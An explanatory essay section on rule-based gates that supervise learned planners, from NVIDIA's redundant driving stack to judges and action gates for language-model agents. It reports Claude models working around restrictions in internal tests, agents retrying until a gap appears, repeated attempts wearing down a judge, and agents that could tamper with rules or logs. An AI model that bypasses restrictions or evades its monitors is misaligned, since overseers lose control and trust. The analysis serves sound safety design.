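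### A conventional driving system beside a learned one

NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for self-driving cars, describes a shift from separate modules for detection, prediction and planning to large models that handle several of these tasks at once. The company thus accepts much of the argument for end-to-end learning, but it has not relied on the learned model alone. NVIDIA says its DRIVE AV software combines an end-to-end system, which runs a model called Alpamayo, with a conventional, safety-certified system for perception and planning. In the Mercedes-Benz CLA, it says, the conventional system runs in parallel to provide redundancy in sensing, planning and execution.

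NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* calls the checks on Alpamayo independent. The trade site SelfDrivingCars360 describes the guardrails in NVIDIA's safety software as rule-based functions designed to stay within defined bounds. They work alongside a conventional safety system that includes automatic emergency braking.

Such a guard can use the same stopping-distance rule as the supervisor of the small rover in the neural Simplex experiments. For a car that travels at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) and brakes at 7 m/s², the guard would reject any path that came within 14 metres of an obstacle, plus a margin for the delay before braking. The rule is the same whether a person, a conventional planner or Alpamayo chose the path.

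But the guard must detect the obstacle. NVIDIA notes that the older modular approach used several neural networks for perception. If the conventional system also uses them, both systems may miss the same half-hidden pedestrian. The guard should therefore be better at catching a bad plan for a visible obstacle than an obstacle the planner has missed.

NVIDIA links the design to the CLA's top award from Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme. That award covers the whole car, including crash protection, so it doesn't measure how often the conventional system corrects the learned one.

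### Networks that work around rules

A network that estimates temperatures makes the same mistakes whatever rules supervise it, but a planner may learn that the gate has blocked its proposal and try something else. In the tests by Hong and colleagues, the second attempt was often a permitted way to complete the task. In Ray's comparison of 389 tasks run both with and without the strict judge, the judge prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but another 5 succeeded only when it was present. Because the gate changes what the agent does next, recordings of an ungated agent cannot be used to predict how safe it will be with a gate.

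More capable agents may also look for gaps in the rules. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that in most of the unintended behaviour it had found in its Claude models, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

This undermines Littlewood and Rushby's bound, p_A × p_B, which holds only if the network is equally likely to fail whether or not the supervisor has a gap. In the earlier example, with a 1% chance of a gap, the bound was 1 in 100,000. If the planner keeps trying alternatives and, when a gap exists, finds and uses it in 1 task out of 10, the probability of failure is at least 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times the bound.

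Repeated attempts also wear down a judge. If a judge misses a fraction β of harmful actions and its misses are independent, then the probability that at least one of *H* harmful attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − β)^H.

If a judge misses 1% of forbidden actions and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through in 50 attempts is about 40%. Stopping the task after the first block, as Anthropic's classifier does, prevents this buildup of risk, but it also prevents the harmless retries that helped Hong and colleagues' agents. A designer could allow retries after an ordinary mistake, such as an attempt to cancel the wrong ticket, and end the task after a more serious one.

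If a fuel valve physically cannot open while the thermocouple reads above 1,550 °C, the rule has no gaps and the network's skill at planning makes no difference, provided that the network cannot influence the thermocouple or change the rule. Designers of the older systems could largely assume that it couldn't, because a network that turned images into temperatures had no way to do either. An agent with access to a computer might, so its designers have to keep the rules, the log and the sources of the facts out of its reach.

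### Why gate actions anyway?

The strongest argument for gating actions is that the gate works without anyone having to interpret the network's weights or trust the model's explanation of its reasons. The airline rules of Hong and colleagues blocked the same calls whether GPT-4o or GPT-5 made them, although GPT-4o broke the rules more than twice as often as GPT-5 when they weren't enforced. A company can replace its language model and keep the gate, but it still has to test the two together. Better training doesn't make the gate unnecessary. Anthropic said after its October findings that training alone may not be enough to prevent unintended actions, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

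Limiting what the network can propose also restores some of the old design's simplicity. In the distillation study, the language model could reason about anything, but only two numbers reached the column, which made it possible to check every proposal against nine limits. If the model could also rewrite the control software or message the operators, those limits would cover only a small part of what it could do.

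Engineers can also use a gate's log to improve the gate. Rosenthal could trace 534 blocks to one badly placed limit because the log recorded the cause and margin of every decision. The fault would have been much harder to find with a learned judge that returned only a score. But the log covers only what the rules test for. In the runs where the language model's target drifted, the log recorded the first steps as accepted, with a positive margin on all nine limits.
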